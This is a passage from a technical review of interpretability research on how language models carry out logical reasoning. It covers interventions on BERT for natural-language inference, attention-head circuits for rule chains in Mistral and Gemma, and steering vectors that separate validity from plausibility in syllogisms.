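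However, a group needed to contain only one swap for which natural logic predicts a changed answer. As with the competence score of Davies and colleagues, a swap that has no effect counts as a success wherever no change is predicted, and such swaps could make up much of the 38.3%. The researchers also tried slightly different causal models, which all did worse. But one, in which the variable also depended on the premise's subject noun, reached 37.2%, and a gap of 11 problems in 1,000 is weak evidence about exactly what the state encodes.

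BERT was trained on full sentences and on pairs of phrases labelled with the relation between them. Without the phrase pairs, its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The experiment therefore shows that BERT can use intermediate relations it has been taught, at least on some problems, but not that it would discover them from the final answers alone. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which grew out of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, teaches the model more directly by making agreement with the causal model under swaps part of the training.

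### Removing a feature and keeping only that feature

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* used erasure to study the same two variables. It tested five versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the NLI-XY dataset, which Rozanova and colleagues had made by inserting word pairs into upward and downward contexts. NLI-XY also includes pairs of unrelated words, for which the answer is always "does not entail". In the group's earlier probing study, large models trained only on MNLI encoded monotonicity poorly. Further training on HELP, which has a better balance of upward and downward contexts, made monotonicity easier to decode and improved the models' answers.

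The experimenters applied iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to the last hidden state before the final classifier. These are the results for RoBERTa trained on MNLI and HELP:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 80.6% → 40.2% | 79.8% → 79.9% |
| Monotonicity of the context | 87.7% → 41.4% | 79.8% → 79.7% |
| Combination of the two | 64.5% → 20.5% | 79.8% → 80.1% |
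| Correct answer (entails or not) | 78.1% → 40.6% | 79.8% → 78.2% |

The two variables fully determine the correct answer, so if the model uses neither, as the usual reasoning would conclude, it needs some other cue that happens to predict the answer. Removing the answer itself (bottom row) also had almost no effect, which is even harder to explain this way because a model can't answer correctly without information about the answer. This removal is a positive control, an intervention that should have a large effect if the method works. In a second RoBERTa model with different fine-tuning, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points, although removing either variable alone still didn't lower it.

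One explanation is that INLP removed too few directions. A hidden state in these RoBERTa models has 1,024 numbers, and each round of INLP removes only a few directions when the property has two or three values. If three directions each carry enough information for the final classifier and the probes find only one, removing that one doesn't change the prediction. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* suggests this redundancy as a possible cause.

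The random-direction control doesn't help here. Ten random directions out of 1,024 contain on average about 1% of a state's squared length, so removing them also does almost nothing, and it is uninformative to find that the targeted removal does no more damage. With many labels, even random removal does severe damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removing a grammatical property with 41 labels from BERT took 779 projections in a 768-dimensional space, and the same number of random projections reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94% to under 5%. The result of an INLP experiment therefore depends heavily on how many labels the property has, which is unrelated to how much the model relies on it.

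The probes also probably failed to remove all the linear information. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* discounts nonlinear information, arguing that the final classifier is linear and couldn't use it. But that classifier still answered 78% of the problems correctly from states in which linear probes could no longer find the answer. If the classifier is linear, the states still contained linear information that the probes missed. They may have had too little data, since the NLI-XY training set has fewer than 3,000 examples. If the classifier is not linear, the paper's reason for discounting nonlinear information is wrong.

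The paper's alternative is "mnestic" probing, from the Greek for memory. If P is the projection that removes the directions INLP has found, then amnesic probing uses Ph and mnestic probing uses (I − P)h, which keeps those directions and deletes everything else. Mnestic probing turns the earlier state (2, 1), where the first number is validity, into (2, 0). Removing the directions tests whether they are necessary for the answer, while keeping only them tests whether they are sufficient. In the example with three redundant directions, the one the probes found would be sufficient.

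This version gave clearer results. Restoring the directions for the correct answer, or for the combination of the two variables, raised accuracy much faster than restoring random directions. Restoring the directions for the word relation raised it almost as fast. For monotonicity, the rise was not dramatically faster than for random directions, so the experiment doesn't establish that the final classifier needs the monotonicity directions in particular.

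The result for the word relation needs some caution because the answer also depends on the context. Someone who knew only this relation could correctly reject the unrelated pairs but would have to guess on the rest. On the NLI-XY test set, their best possible score would be about 60%, roughly what a model would get by always answering "does not entail". If the word-relation directions bring accuracy back toward 80%, they must also carry information about the context or the answer. According to the paper, directions chosen by a probe can include correlated features, and accuracy tends to rise as more of the state is restored, whichever directions come first, so mnestic results also need several random selections of directions for comparison.

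### Larger models without training on the task

The networks in these experiments were small, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and the researchers had fine-tuned most of them for NLI. Fine-tuning could have created the structure that the researchers found with their interventions. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using two general-purpose language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, without changing their weights.

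Their problems contain one or three assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model answers "true", "false" or "unknown". The proposed causal model has two intermediate variables. The match m is 1 if an assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. The relative polarity ρ is the product of the two sentences' polarities, where an affirmative sentence counts as +1 and a negated one as −1. The answer depends on mρ:

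- +1 means "true"
- −1 means "false"
- 0 means "unknown"

In the example, m = 1 and ρ = (−1)(+1) = −1, so the claim is false. If the claim were "John visited PlaceB", m would be 0 and the answer would be "unknown", whatever the polarities. Negation reverses the answer, as in the natural-logic table, but the answer depends on an exact match instead of the relation between a specific and a general word, so the experiment doesn't test monotonicity.

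Doan and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace for each variable and scored it by its worst result across several controls rather than its average. At the last token of the claim, the scores for relative polarity were 99.8% in Phi-4 Mini and 99.9% in Qwen3-8B. For the match, they were 88.4% and 90.7%. Scrambling these subspaces reduced accuracy by 43 to 60 percentage points more than scrambling random subspaces of the same size.

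The two variables also worked together as the causal model predicts. Starting from a problem with no matching assumption, the researchers tried to produce a specific "true" or "false" answer. Changing only one subspace succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, while changing both succeeded 63% to 98% of the time. The polarity subspace, found using only "did not", also worked for other expressions such as "never" and "failed to". On a selection of naturally written sentences from MNLI, swapping values in this subspace moved the model's preference between "true" and "false" as predicted in 84% to 95% of cases.

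A different kind of swap showed that this subspace does not encode relative polarity in the same way in every problem. When the source and base problems both had a matching assumption, copying the same relative polarity preserved the answer at least 85% of the time. When the source had no matching assumption, copying should still have preserved the answer, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. In problems with a match, "same polarity" and "true" always go together, so Doan and colleagues cannot tell whether the subspace encodes a step toward the answer or the model's decision itself.

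## Rule chains in propositional logic

A model can solve Doan and colleagues' problems just by comparing a claim with a matching assumption. Problems with rules require another step. Given "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", a model asked about C has to select the first rule before it can identify the relevant facts. If it does this internally, an intervention that redirects it to the second rule should produce the answer that rule supports.

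### One question and two rules

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, tested this prediction on problems with five variables, two rules and three facts. The question is always about the conclusion of one of the rules:

- Rules: "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- Facts: A and D are true, and B is false.
- Question: What is C's truth value?
- Solution: A is true. A or B implies C. C is true.

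Here the second rule is irrelevant. If the question were about E, the second rule would be relevant instead, and the solution would start with D. If the first rule contained "and" instead of "or", the solution would start with "B is false" and end with C as "undetermined", since C could still be true for some other reason.

The prompts included several solved examples, and the models wrote out solutions in the same form. The researchers studied the point just before the first word of the solution, because a model that writes "A" there must already have selected a rule and a fact without any written steps. On "or" problems, every wrong solution started with the wrong letter. Mistral-7B solved about 70% of these problems and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B solved 86% of a set that also included "and" problems.

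### Four groups of attention heads

The attention step in each layer consists of several units called heads, 32 per layer in Mistral-7B. For every token, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each of them a vector. Leaving out scaling constants, the weight that position i gives to an earlier position j, and the head's output at i, are

weight(i, j) ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)
output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

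An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, and its values determine what information it takes. Replacing only one of the three therefore shows whether the choice of positions or the information taken from them matters.

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. To find one, Hong and colleagues used interchange interventions, copying one head's activity from a problem about E into the same problem about C. If Δ is the logit of D minus the logit of A, the head's score is

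(Δ_patched − Δ_C) / (Δ_E − Δ_C)

The score is 0 if the copy changes nothing, and 1 if the model now prefers D as strongly as when the question is about E. Only a small set of heads had a substantial effect. The other main component of each layer, which processes every token separately, mostly scored below 0.1. The researchers sorted the important heads into four groups.

From the token for the question's variable, C in our example, rule-locating heads attend to the place where C appears as a rule's conclusion. One such head in Gemma-2-9B puts over 85% of its attention within the problem on that word, and the clearest one in Mistral-7B puts 93% there. Attention weights alone don't show that the model uses what the head attends to, so the researchers also swapped the order of the two rules. The swap doesn't change the correct answer, but copying only the keys from the swapped version should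 direct a rule-locating head to the wrong rule. In Mistral-7B, the three sets of keys that did the most damage when copied all belonged to rule-locating heads. In Gemma-2-9B, three of the four most influential sets did.

Mover heads carry the result to the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its solution. In Gemma-2-9B, the main mover head gives about 50% of its attention to the question's variable, five times as much as to any other token. Replacing its values had a large effect, while replacing its queries or keys did not. We would expect this from a head that attends to the same position whatever the question and passes on the information there.

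At the colon, fact-processing heads attend to the facts. One such head in Gemma-2-9B puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence that states the relevant fact. To test these heads, the researchers swapped the truth values of A and B, so that the correct solution started with B. In Mistral-7B, copying the keys of the fact sentences for one set of four heads (two of them fact-processing heads) scored 0.34, far higher than any other set of keys.

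Decision heads attend to the letter the model is about to write. When Gemma-2-9B answers correctly, one of these heads puts about 80% of its attention on that letter. In the experiment with exchanged truth values, copying the query of Mistral-7B's strongest decision head scored about 0.28, while copying the decision heads' keys from the fact sentences had little effect. These heads therefore seem to depend on information from the fact-processing heads instead of reading the truth values directly.

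The two smaller models also use their rule-locating and decision heads again later in the solution, when they have to write out the rule.

### Is the circuit sufficient and necessary?

A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the model's behaviour when the rest of the model contributes nothing relevant, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. To test sufficiency, Hong and colleagues let the circuit's heads respond normally to the question and fixed the remaining heads to their values for the other question. They then divided the resulting preference for the correct letter by the intact model's preference. A result of 1 means full recovery, and −1 means the model prefers the answer to the other question just as strongly.

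| Heads that respond to the actual question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Full circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads are enough to restore 94% of the preference. However, the test compares A with D, which belong to different rules, so a model that found the right rule but ignored the truth values could still prefer A. This may be why Gemma-2-9B keeps a slight preference for the correct letter without its fact-processing heads. The high figures are strong evidence about how the model selects a rule, but the evidence that it then selects the true fact comes mainly from exchanging the truth values, where individual groups had only partial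 effects.

The fixed heads can also supply information, because their values come from a prompt with the same rules and facts. Whatever the model worked out about these before reading the question is still available. The researchers exclude this earlier processing from their definition of a reasoning circuit, and they describe verifying sufficiency as a major open problem.

The lower rows of the table show that each group is necessary within the circuit when all the heads outside the circuit are held fixed. If those heads were free to change, they might compensate for a missing group. Something similar made part of Mistral-7B's circuit hard to find. Replacing either of two rule-locating heads in layer 9 individually had only a weak effect, but replacing their whole group of four together had a strong one. Chen, Yan and Pan (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical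 Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object more generally that several circuits may implement the same function, in which case removing one can shift the computation to another.

### What the models have in common

All three models contain the four groups, and in all of them the main computation begins only after the question. Hong and colleagues call this "lazy" reasoning. The rules and facts come before the question, so a model could instead work out both C and E in advance and look up the one it needs. The researchers also trained a three-layer network on these problems alone, and it solved all of them with a less modular computation. When the question was about E, a linear probe could already read the correct first letter from the second layer. When it was about C, the first two layers produced a partial answer that the third refined.

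The researchers analyzed Gemma-2-27B only partially, without a sufficiency test, because they had limited computing power. Its circuit seems to be more parallel, since some fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of going through the decision heads. The model also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". To find them, the researchers changed one word into the other while keeping one premise true and one false. The solution should start with the true premise for "or", because that premise is enough to establish C, and with the false premise for "and", because that premise stops the rule from applying. Two heads in layer 23 strongly influenced this choice. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a model uses the meaning of a logical word.

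Chen and colleagues went beyond implication, giving Qwen3-8B short prompts that covered eleven laws of propositional logic, such as "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not". They analysed the 224 of 370 cases in which the model answered correctly both before and after a change to one fact. When they copied hidden states between two versions of the example prompt that differed in B's truth value, the effect on the answer was largest at the word for that truth value in early layers, then at the closing bracket, and finally at "is". Across the dataset, the states of the truth-value words still influenced the answer in late layers, which fits the finding that Gemma and Mistral use the facts late. But these prompts contain no competing rules, and the researchers say they can't rule out that the model uses sophisticated statistical shortcuts.

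### Heads for the steps of a written search

In the experiments on first letters, the model has to find the rule and the fact before writing anything. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies models that write out a longer search. The prompt demonstrates a fixed format. At each step, the model selects one or two facts from a list of known facts, names a rule by its number, states the conclusion and adds it to the list.

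The researchers first looked for words to which four models gave a probability below 0.8. Most of these occurred where a model had to decide which known fact to use, whether to add another, or which rule to apply. Once the model has made these choices, the rest of the solution is largely predictable.

For each decision, the researchers built pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that should change the decision. In one pair, the rule "If L then N" is number 3 in one version and number 2 in the other, so a model that has selected L should give a different rule number in each. They copied each head's activity from the original prompt into the altered one and measured how much this raised the probability of the original choice. Copying at the changed words identifies heads that read the facts or rules, while copying just before the decision identifies heads that make the choice. The reading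 heads were mostly in earlier layers. Copying the activity of a single head in Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of the original rule choice by more than 30 percentage points.

The researchers then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, about 1% of all heads for each decision. The table shows the percentage of reasoning steps that were correct afterwards on new problems of the same kind:

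| Decision whose heads the researchers removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which fact to use | 25.4 | 42.3 | 15.5 | 36.3 |
| Whether to add another fact | 1.2 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 60.5 |
| Which rule to apply | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

With no attention heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B got about 50% of steps right and Qwen3-8B about 65%. Removing a random 3% of heads hurt performance much less than removing the selected heads.

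A model could also fail because it no longer writes its solutions in the right format. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with all three groups of heads removed, between 89.6% and 100% of solutions still had the right format in every model except Qwen3-4B, where the figure was 8.8%. In one problem that Phi-4 got wrong without the heads, Rex is a "jompus" (the words are invented so that the model can't rely on general knowledge), and two rules, numbers 5 and 6, are about jompuses. The intact model applied those two. Without the heads, it applied rules 1 to 7 in numerical order and concluded that Rex is a "numpus", which doesn't follow from the problem, but it still copied "numpus" into its list of known facts.

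The same heads matter for problems written in English. With them removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.8% and Phi-4 41.0% on ProofWriter, counting only solutions that kept the format; guessing among the three answers would score 33.3%. The heads also affect other tasks. Removing all three groups lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than removing random heads did, but by far less than on the logic problems.

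The evidence that models pick up the search strategy itself is weaker. Suppose a model has just derived L while an older fact, P, is still unused. A breadth-first search uses P next, and a depth-first search continues from L. The researchers switched the strategy in the demonstrations and looked for heads that carried the difference. The effects were smaller and more spread out than for the three decisions. The researchers also reworded the format in two ways. For most roles, at least three of the top five heads stayed the same, but for the heads that favour a strategy, only one or two of the top three did. The reworded prompts kept the same sequence of steps, so the result may not extend to reasoning in other formats.

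### Following a dependency without a concept of implication

These circuits are evidence that models track what a conclusion depends on. In the example, C depends on the rule "A or B implies C" and on the fact that A is true. When researchers change the internal signal for which variable the question concerns, the model switches to the other rule. Changing the signal for which premise is true shifts it toward the other premise. Random damage would not explain why both changes go in the logically expected direction.

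However, each chain in *A Implies B* has only one rule, so the model never has to derive an intermediate fact, such as "Fiona is cold", and then use it. Nguyen and colleagues' problems do require such facts, but the model writes each one down before using it. It can then read the fact from the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could hold it in its hidden states alone. Zhong and colleagues' probes for whole proof graphs are more relevant to that question.

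It is also unclear whether any of these models represents implication as such. They find the question's variable at the end of a rule, go to the letters at the beginning, and select the one with the right truth value. These steps would work just as well if "implies" were a meaningless word that linked the two halves of a sentence. A better test would reverse the rule to "C implies A or B". We could not then infer C from A, but a model that merely links letters in the same rule might still conclude that C is true. A circuit can pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity without containing an abstract concept, as *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2025) concludes about its own circuit for syllogisms.

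## Logical validity and plausibility in syllogisms

Syllogisms directly test a model's ability to judge whether an argument is valid, which it doesn't need when linking letters through a rule. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which relate three categories using "all", "some", "no" or "some ... not". Any form can take any content, so researchers can combine valid and invalid forms with believable and unbelievable conclusions to check whether a model responds to validity or believability.

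### Content effects in people and models

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect, or belief bias. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) describe a 1983 experiment in which participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. In their own experiments, both people and language models such as GPT-3.5 were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones.

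Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for its cause inside ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms use ten sets of related categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and cover all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic. Half of the conclusions are plausible, which here means true in the real world. The table gives one example of each kind and the accuracy of two models that had to answer "valid" or "invalid" immediately:

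| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. | Some dogs are canines. | 100% | 97.3% |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. | Some dogs are cats. | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. | Some dogs are canines. | 67.5% | 90.8% |
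| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. | No dogs are canines. | 98.0% | 97.1% |

(The valid examples assume that every category has at least one member.)

If A is the accuracy on a group of arguments, the size of the content effect is

CE = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the bias ranges from 0.063 to 0.418 across the ten models, and is 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.213 for Qwen3-14B. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, it never exceeded 0.147. A model can have a low bias without reasoning well, since always answering "valid" also gives a bias of 0. The paper therefore also reports accuracy multiplied by one minus the bias.

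Seven of the ten models did worst on valid arguments with implausible conclusions, whereas the people in the 1983 experiment mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments. One possible reason is that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. A model that rejects the argument about canines and cats may be reacting to "All canines are cats" rather than to the conclusion.

Psychologists disagree about whether belief lowers people's threshold for answering "valid" or makes valid and invalid arguments harder to tell apart. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) discusses evidence that comparing raw accuracies can make a change in threshold look like a change in the ability to tell them apart. The content effect score has the same limitation. Signal detection theory separates the two effects by assuming that each argument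 has a strength drawn from a bell curve and that people answer "valid" when the strength is above some threshold. Under the simplest version of the theory, Qwen3-14B's accuracies imply that valid and invalid arguments are about 3.3 standard deviations apart when the conclusion is plausible and 2.2 when it is implausible. The threshold is also about 1.1 standard deviations stricter for implausible conclusions. Qwen3-14B therefore seems to show both effects, although the estimate depends on a handful of errors.

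### Vectors for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked each model whether the conclusions were true or false on their own, without premises. For both tasks, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer and built steering vectors from differences between averages:

v = mean(h before "valid") − mean(h before "invalid")
p = mean(h before "true") − mean(h before "false")

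They sorted the states by the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, to capture what the model treats as valid or true. To test a vector at a given layer, they added it if the model's original answer was negative ("invalid" or "false") and subtracted it if the answer was positive. Its steering power is the share of answers that flip.

Both vectors had steering power near 0 in early layers and near 1 in late ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that a single direction can control each judgment.

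This result is weaker evidence about validity than it may seem. Adding v to the average state before "invalid" gives exactly the average state before "valid". Once a late layer encodes the model's answer, we would expect adding v there to change that answer, whether or not the model worked it out from the argument's form. The vector also flips correct answers as readily as wrong ones.

The similarity between the two vectors is more surprising. In layers where both had a steering power above 0.75, their average cosine was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two main models. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.) As controls, the researchers built vectors for whether a request is harmless and for whether one category includes another. Their cosines with the validity vector were between −0.17 and 0.13. The category task used the same nouns as the syllogisms, so neither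 shared vocabulary nor the two-answer format explains the similarity. But neither control requires the model to accept or reject a claim. A better control would require it to judge whether a sentence is grammatical or a sum is correct.

Sorting the arguments by the model's answers may also have created some of the similarity. We calculate from the reported accuracies that about 67% of the test arguments Qwen2.5-32B labeled valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it labeled invalid. The validity vector therefore partly reflects plausibility, even if the model represents validity and plausibility along completely separate directions. Sorting by the correct answers would have avoided most of this imbalance.

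### Similarity and the size of the bias

The researchers next tested whether models with more similar vectors have larger content effects. They tested each model with three prompt wordings, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and excluded three combinations in which small models skipped the reasoning. A regression on the remaining 57 combinations, with a separate baseline for each model, gave a coefficient of 0.557 for cosine similarity (p = 0.017), so an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.10 to 1.01.

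The sorting problem could also produce this correlation. When a model relies more on plausibility, the arguments it calls valid differ more in plausibility from those it calls invalid, which moves v closer to p. The bias would then cause the measured similarity rather than result from it.

Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the similarity of the vectors (p = 0.625), so this reduction is also difficult to explain by similarity. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying how the representations develop while the model writes out its reasoning. Perhaps the model works out its answer in the written steps, before it reaches the token where the researchers measured the vectors.

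### Changing one judgment with the other vector

In the cross-steering experiment, the researchers added or subtracted the plausibility vector while the model judged validity, and the validity vector while it judged plausibility. Each vector changed the other judgment. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where steering flipped more than 75% of answers, and the exception, Qwen3-4B, peaked at about 50%. Qwen3-14B, which has a smaller content effect than Qwen2.5-32B, also had fewer layers where cross-steering worked.

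Cross-steering shows that the overlap between the vectors affects the output, which their cosine alone could not show. But most of the effect is expected given the overlap. Suppose v and p are equally long and have a cosine of 0.6. Adding p then moves a state 60% of the way from the average for "invalid" to the average for "valid". If the boundary between the two answers lies halfway, the average invalid argument crosses it. The experiment therefore adds little independent evidence that the model uses plausibility when it judges validity. The reported results also include no cross-steering controls that use a random vector or the harmlessness vector.

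### Attempts to remove the bias

If the two concepts overlap, separating them should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it at one layer while the model judged syllogisms. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. Qwen3-14B's content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and its accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The researchers regard these results as further evidence for their explanation.

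The added vector contains everything that differs between the two tasks, including the answer words and the presence of premises, so its success doesn't show that it separated validity from plausibility. The researchers also chose the layer by its effect on accuracy and bias, which probably exaggerates the improvement.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the intervention may only have changed which arguments the model gets wrong. A model that accepted every valid argument, but rejected only 57% of invalid ones with plausible conclusions and 72% of those with implausible ones, would have almost exactly the reported accuracy and content effect. Qwen3-14B's gain is too large to explain this way, but its new accuracy, 96.70%, is identical to what the paper reports for the same model with step-by-step reasoning. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

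*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) built its steering vector by subtracting the average state before wrong answers from the average state before correct ones. At the best steering strength, the vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58.2% to 73.6%, but it didn't help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-3B. In those two models, steering one way improved accuracy on valid arguments and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones, as we would expect from a vector that only pushes the model toward one of the two answers.

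*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains how this can happen. If most of a model's errors are on one class, for example because it rejects too many valid arguments, then the correct label also tends to differ between the arguments it gets right and those it gets wrong. A vector made by subtracting the average for one group from the average for the other will capture that label.

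Valentino and colleagues then chose the steering direction separately for each argument. Their method finds the training arguments with the most similar hidden states, takes a majority vote among them on whether the new argument is valid, and steers accordingly. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, so its hidden states contained information about validity that the model didn't fully use. That information may only concern the wording, since the training and test arguments appear to share the same syllogistic forms. Recognising a form such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" would be enough to predict whether an argument is valid.

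### A circuit for symbols and its limits

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, an earlier version of *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, searched for the attention heads that complete a syllogism. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured the logit of C minus the logit of B. The model reaches the right answer by correcting an initial mistake:

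1. Some heads favour B, because "All A are" was followed by B earlier in the prompt.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs twice and collect this information at its second occurrence.
3. At the token C, a head in layer 11 reads from the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's logit.
4. Later heads carry this signal and the letter C to the end of the prompt, where C becomes the more likely answer.

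To find the head in layer 11, the researchers replaced the second B with an unused letter, which breaks the chain between A and C, and then copied in individual heads' activity from the intact prompt. The head's weights showed that it generally lowers the logit of whatever letter it attends to. The researchers then tested the circuit by replacing heads' outputs with their averages. Removing the circuit's heads steadily weakened the preference for C, while keeping only those heads fully restored it. The results held when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All ... are" to "Each ... is".

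When the syllogisms used real words, the circuit was necessary whether the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", or false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond". But it was sufficient to restore much of the model's performance only when the premises were true. Kim and colleagues think other heads, which encode knowledge of the world, also influence the answer.

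They tested this by changing only the subject of the argument. The correct last word, "mortal" or "humans", does not depend on whether the argument is about men. In arguments written with letters, changing the subject had almost no average effect on the logit difference. In arguments written with words, it lowered the difference by an average of 0.66, about three times the size of the original difference. The effect varied widely between problems, with a standard deviation of 1.27, so changing the subject must have raised the difference in some of them.

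The circuit was also necessary and sufficient for three other forms of syllogism. GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60% on these three and the original form, none of which contains a negation, and between 4% and 59% on the other 11 valid forms that the researchers tested. Similar patterns of suppression appeared in several other small models, including Llama 3.2 1B.

A model can produce a valid conclusion by suppressing a repeated term, without representing validity. The experiments never required the model to classify arguments as valid or invalid, and they used only valid forms apart from the prompts with a broken chain. They are weaker evidence that the model represents validity than that a symbol-handling mechanism and world knowledge can influence the same output through partly different attention heads.

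### Overlapping concepts or a shared direction

Bertolazzi and colleagues' results have two main interpretations. Models may represent validity as a distinct property, along a direction that overlaps with the one for plausibility. Or they may use a general direction for "true" or "acceptable" for both judgments, in which case the validity vector contains little that is specific to logic.

Research on truth in language models shows how a shared direction could work. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (*Truth-value judgment in language models*, 2024) trained probes to find directions that separate true from false statements. In Llama 2 13B, they then moved the hidden states of a premise toward "false" along such a direction. The probability that the probe assigned to an entailed conclusion fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and the probability it assigned to a contradicted conclusion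 rose. This suggests that the model has a direction for "true given the text so far". Such a direction would track plausibility for a statement on its own and something close to validity for a conclusion that follows its premises in the text. "Some dogs are canines" remains true after premises that don't support it, so a model relying on this direction would wrongly accept the invalid argument in the table.

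These directions also respond to logically irrelevant text. When Schouten and colleagues trained the probes on statements without premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise often moved the probability by about as much as a relevant one.

It is also unclear how general such directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on simple statements can work on logical transformations of them, but that some models lack a consistent truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that these directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks and depend on the instructions in the prompt. This is evidence against a single direction for every kind of truth, but it leaves open whether a model's judgments converge on one in late layers.

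A steering vector may not represent the concept it was built from. In experiments on Gemma 3 4B, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a vector designed to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even if it was wrong. The validity and plausibility vectors can't work only by strengthening the model's existing preference, since they reverse its answers, but they too may not represent the concepts they are named after.

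The shared direction seems the better explanation of the late-layer vectors. Both vectors come from states just before the model accepts or rejects something, and the researchers sorted those states by that decision. Earlier layers could still process logical form and plausibility separately, as the GPT-2 circuit suggests, and combine them only when choosing an answer. If plausibility only added a fixed amount along a shared direction, that would not explain why Qwen3-14B seems worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when their conclusions are implausible.

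A better experiment would give both tasks the same answer labels, "A" and "B", and reverse their meaning in half of the prompts, so that the labels cancel out in the averages. It would sort arguments by the correct answer and balance plausibility within each group. Researchers could then use the projection step from INLP to remove the validity vector's component along the plausibility vector, leaving a remainder r.

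With a cosine of 0.6, r would keep 80% of v's length, which is enough for a meaningful test. If models represent validity separately, steering along r should change validity judgments much more than steering along random directions does, while leaving judgments about single statements the same. If models have only a general direction for acceptance, r should change validity judgments no more than random directions do, and p should also change judgments about grammar or arithmetic.

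A positive result for r could still reflect the wording of particular syllogisms. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* proposes testing whether a vector learned from one inference rule transfers to another. A validity vector learned from syllogisms should also work on arguments such as the one about Fiona, which has a different form and uses none of their categories.

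## Dependencies between the steps of a problem

A syllogism reaches its conclusion in one step. In a longer argument, later steps use the results of earlier ones. For example, the step that concludes "Fiona is green" uses the earlier result "Fiona is cold". If a model follows such an argument internally, its hidden states should encode the intermediate result, and changing that result should change the conclusions the model draws from it. Researchers have looked for such dependencies in chained sums, where each intermediate result is a number, and in ProofWriter proofs.

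### When a model works out each value

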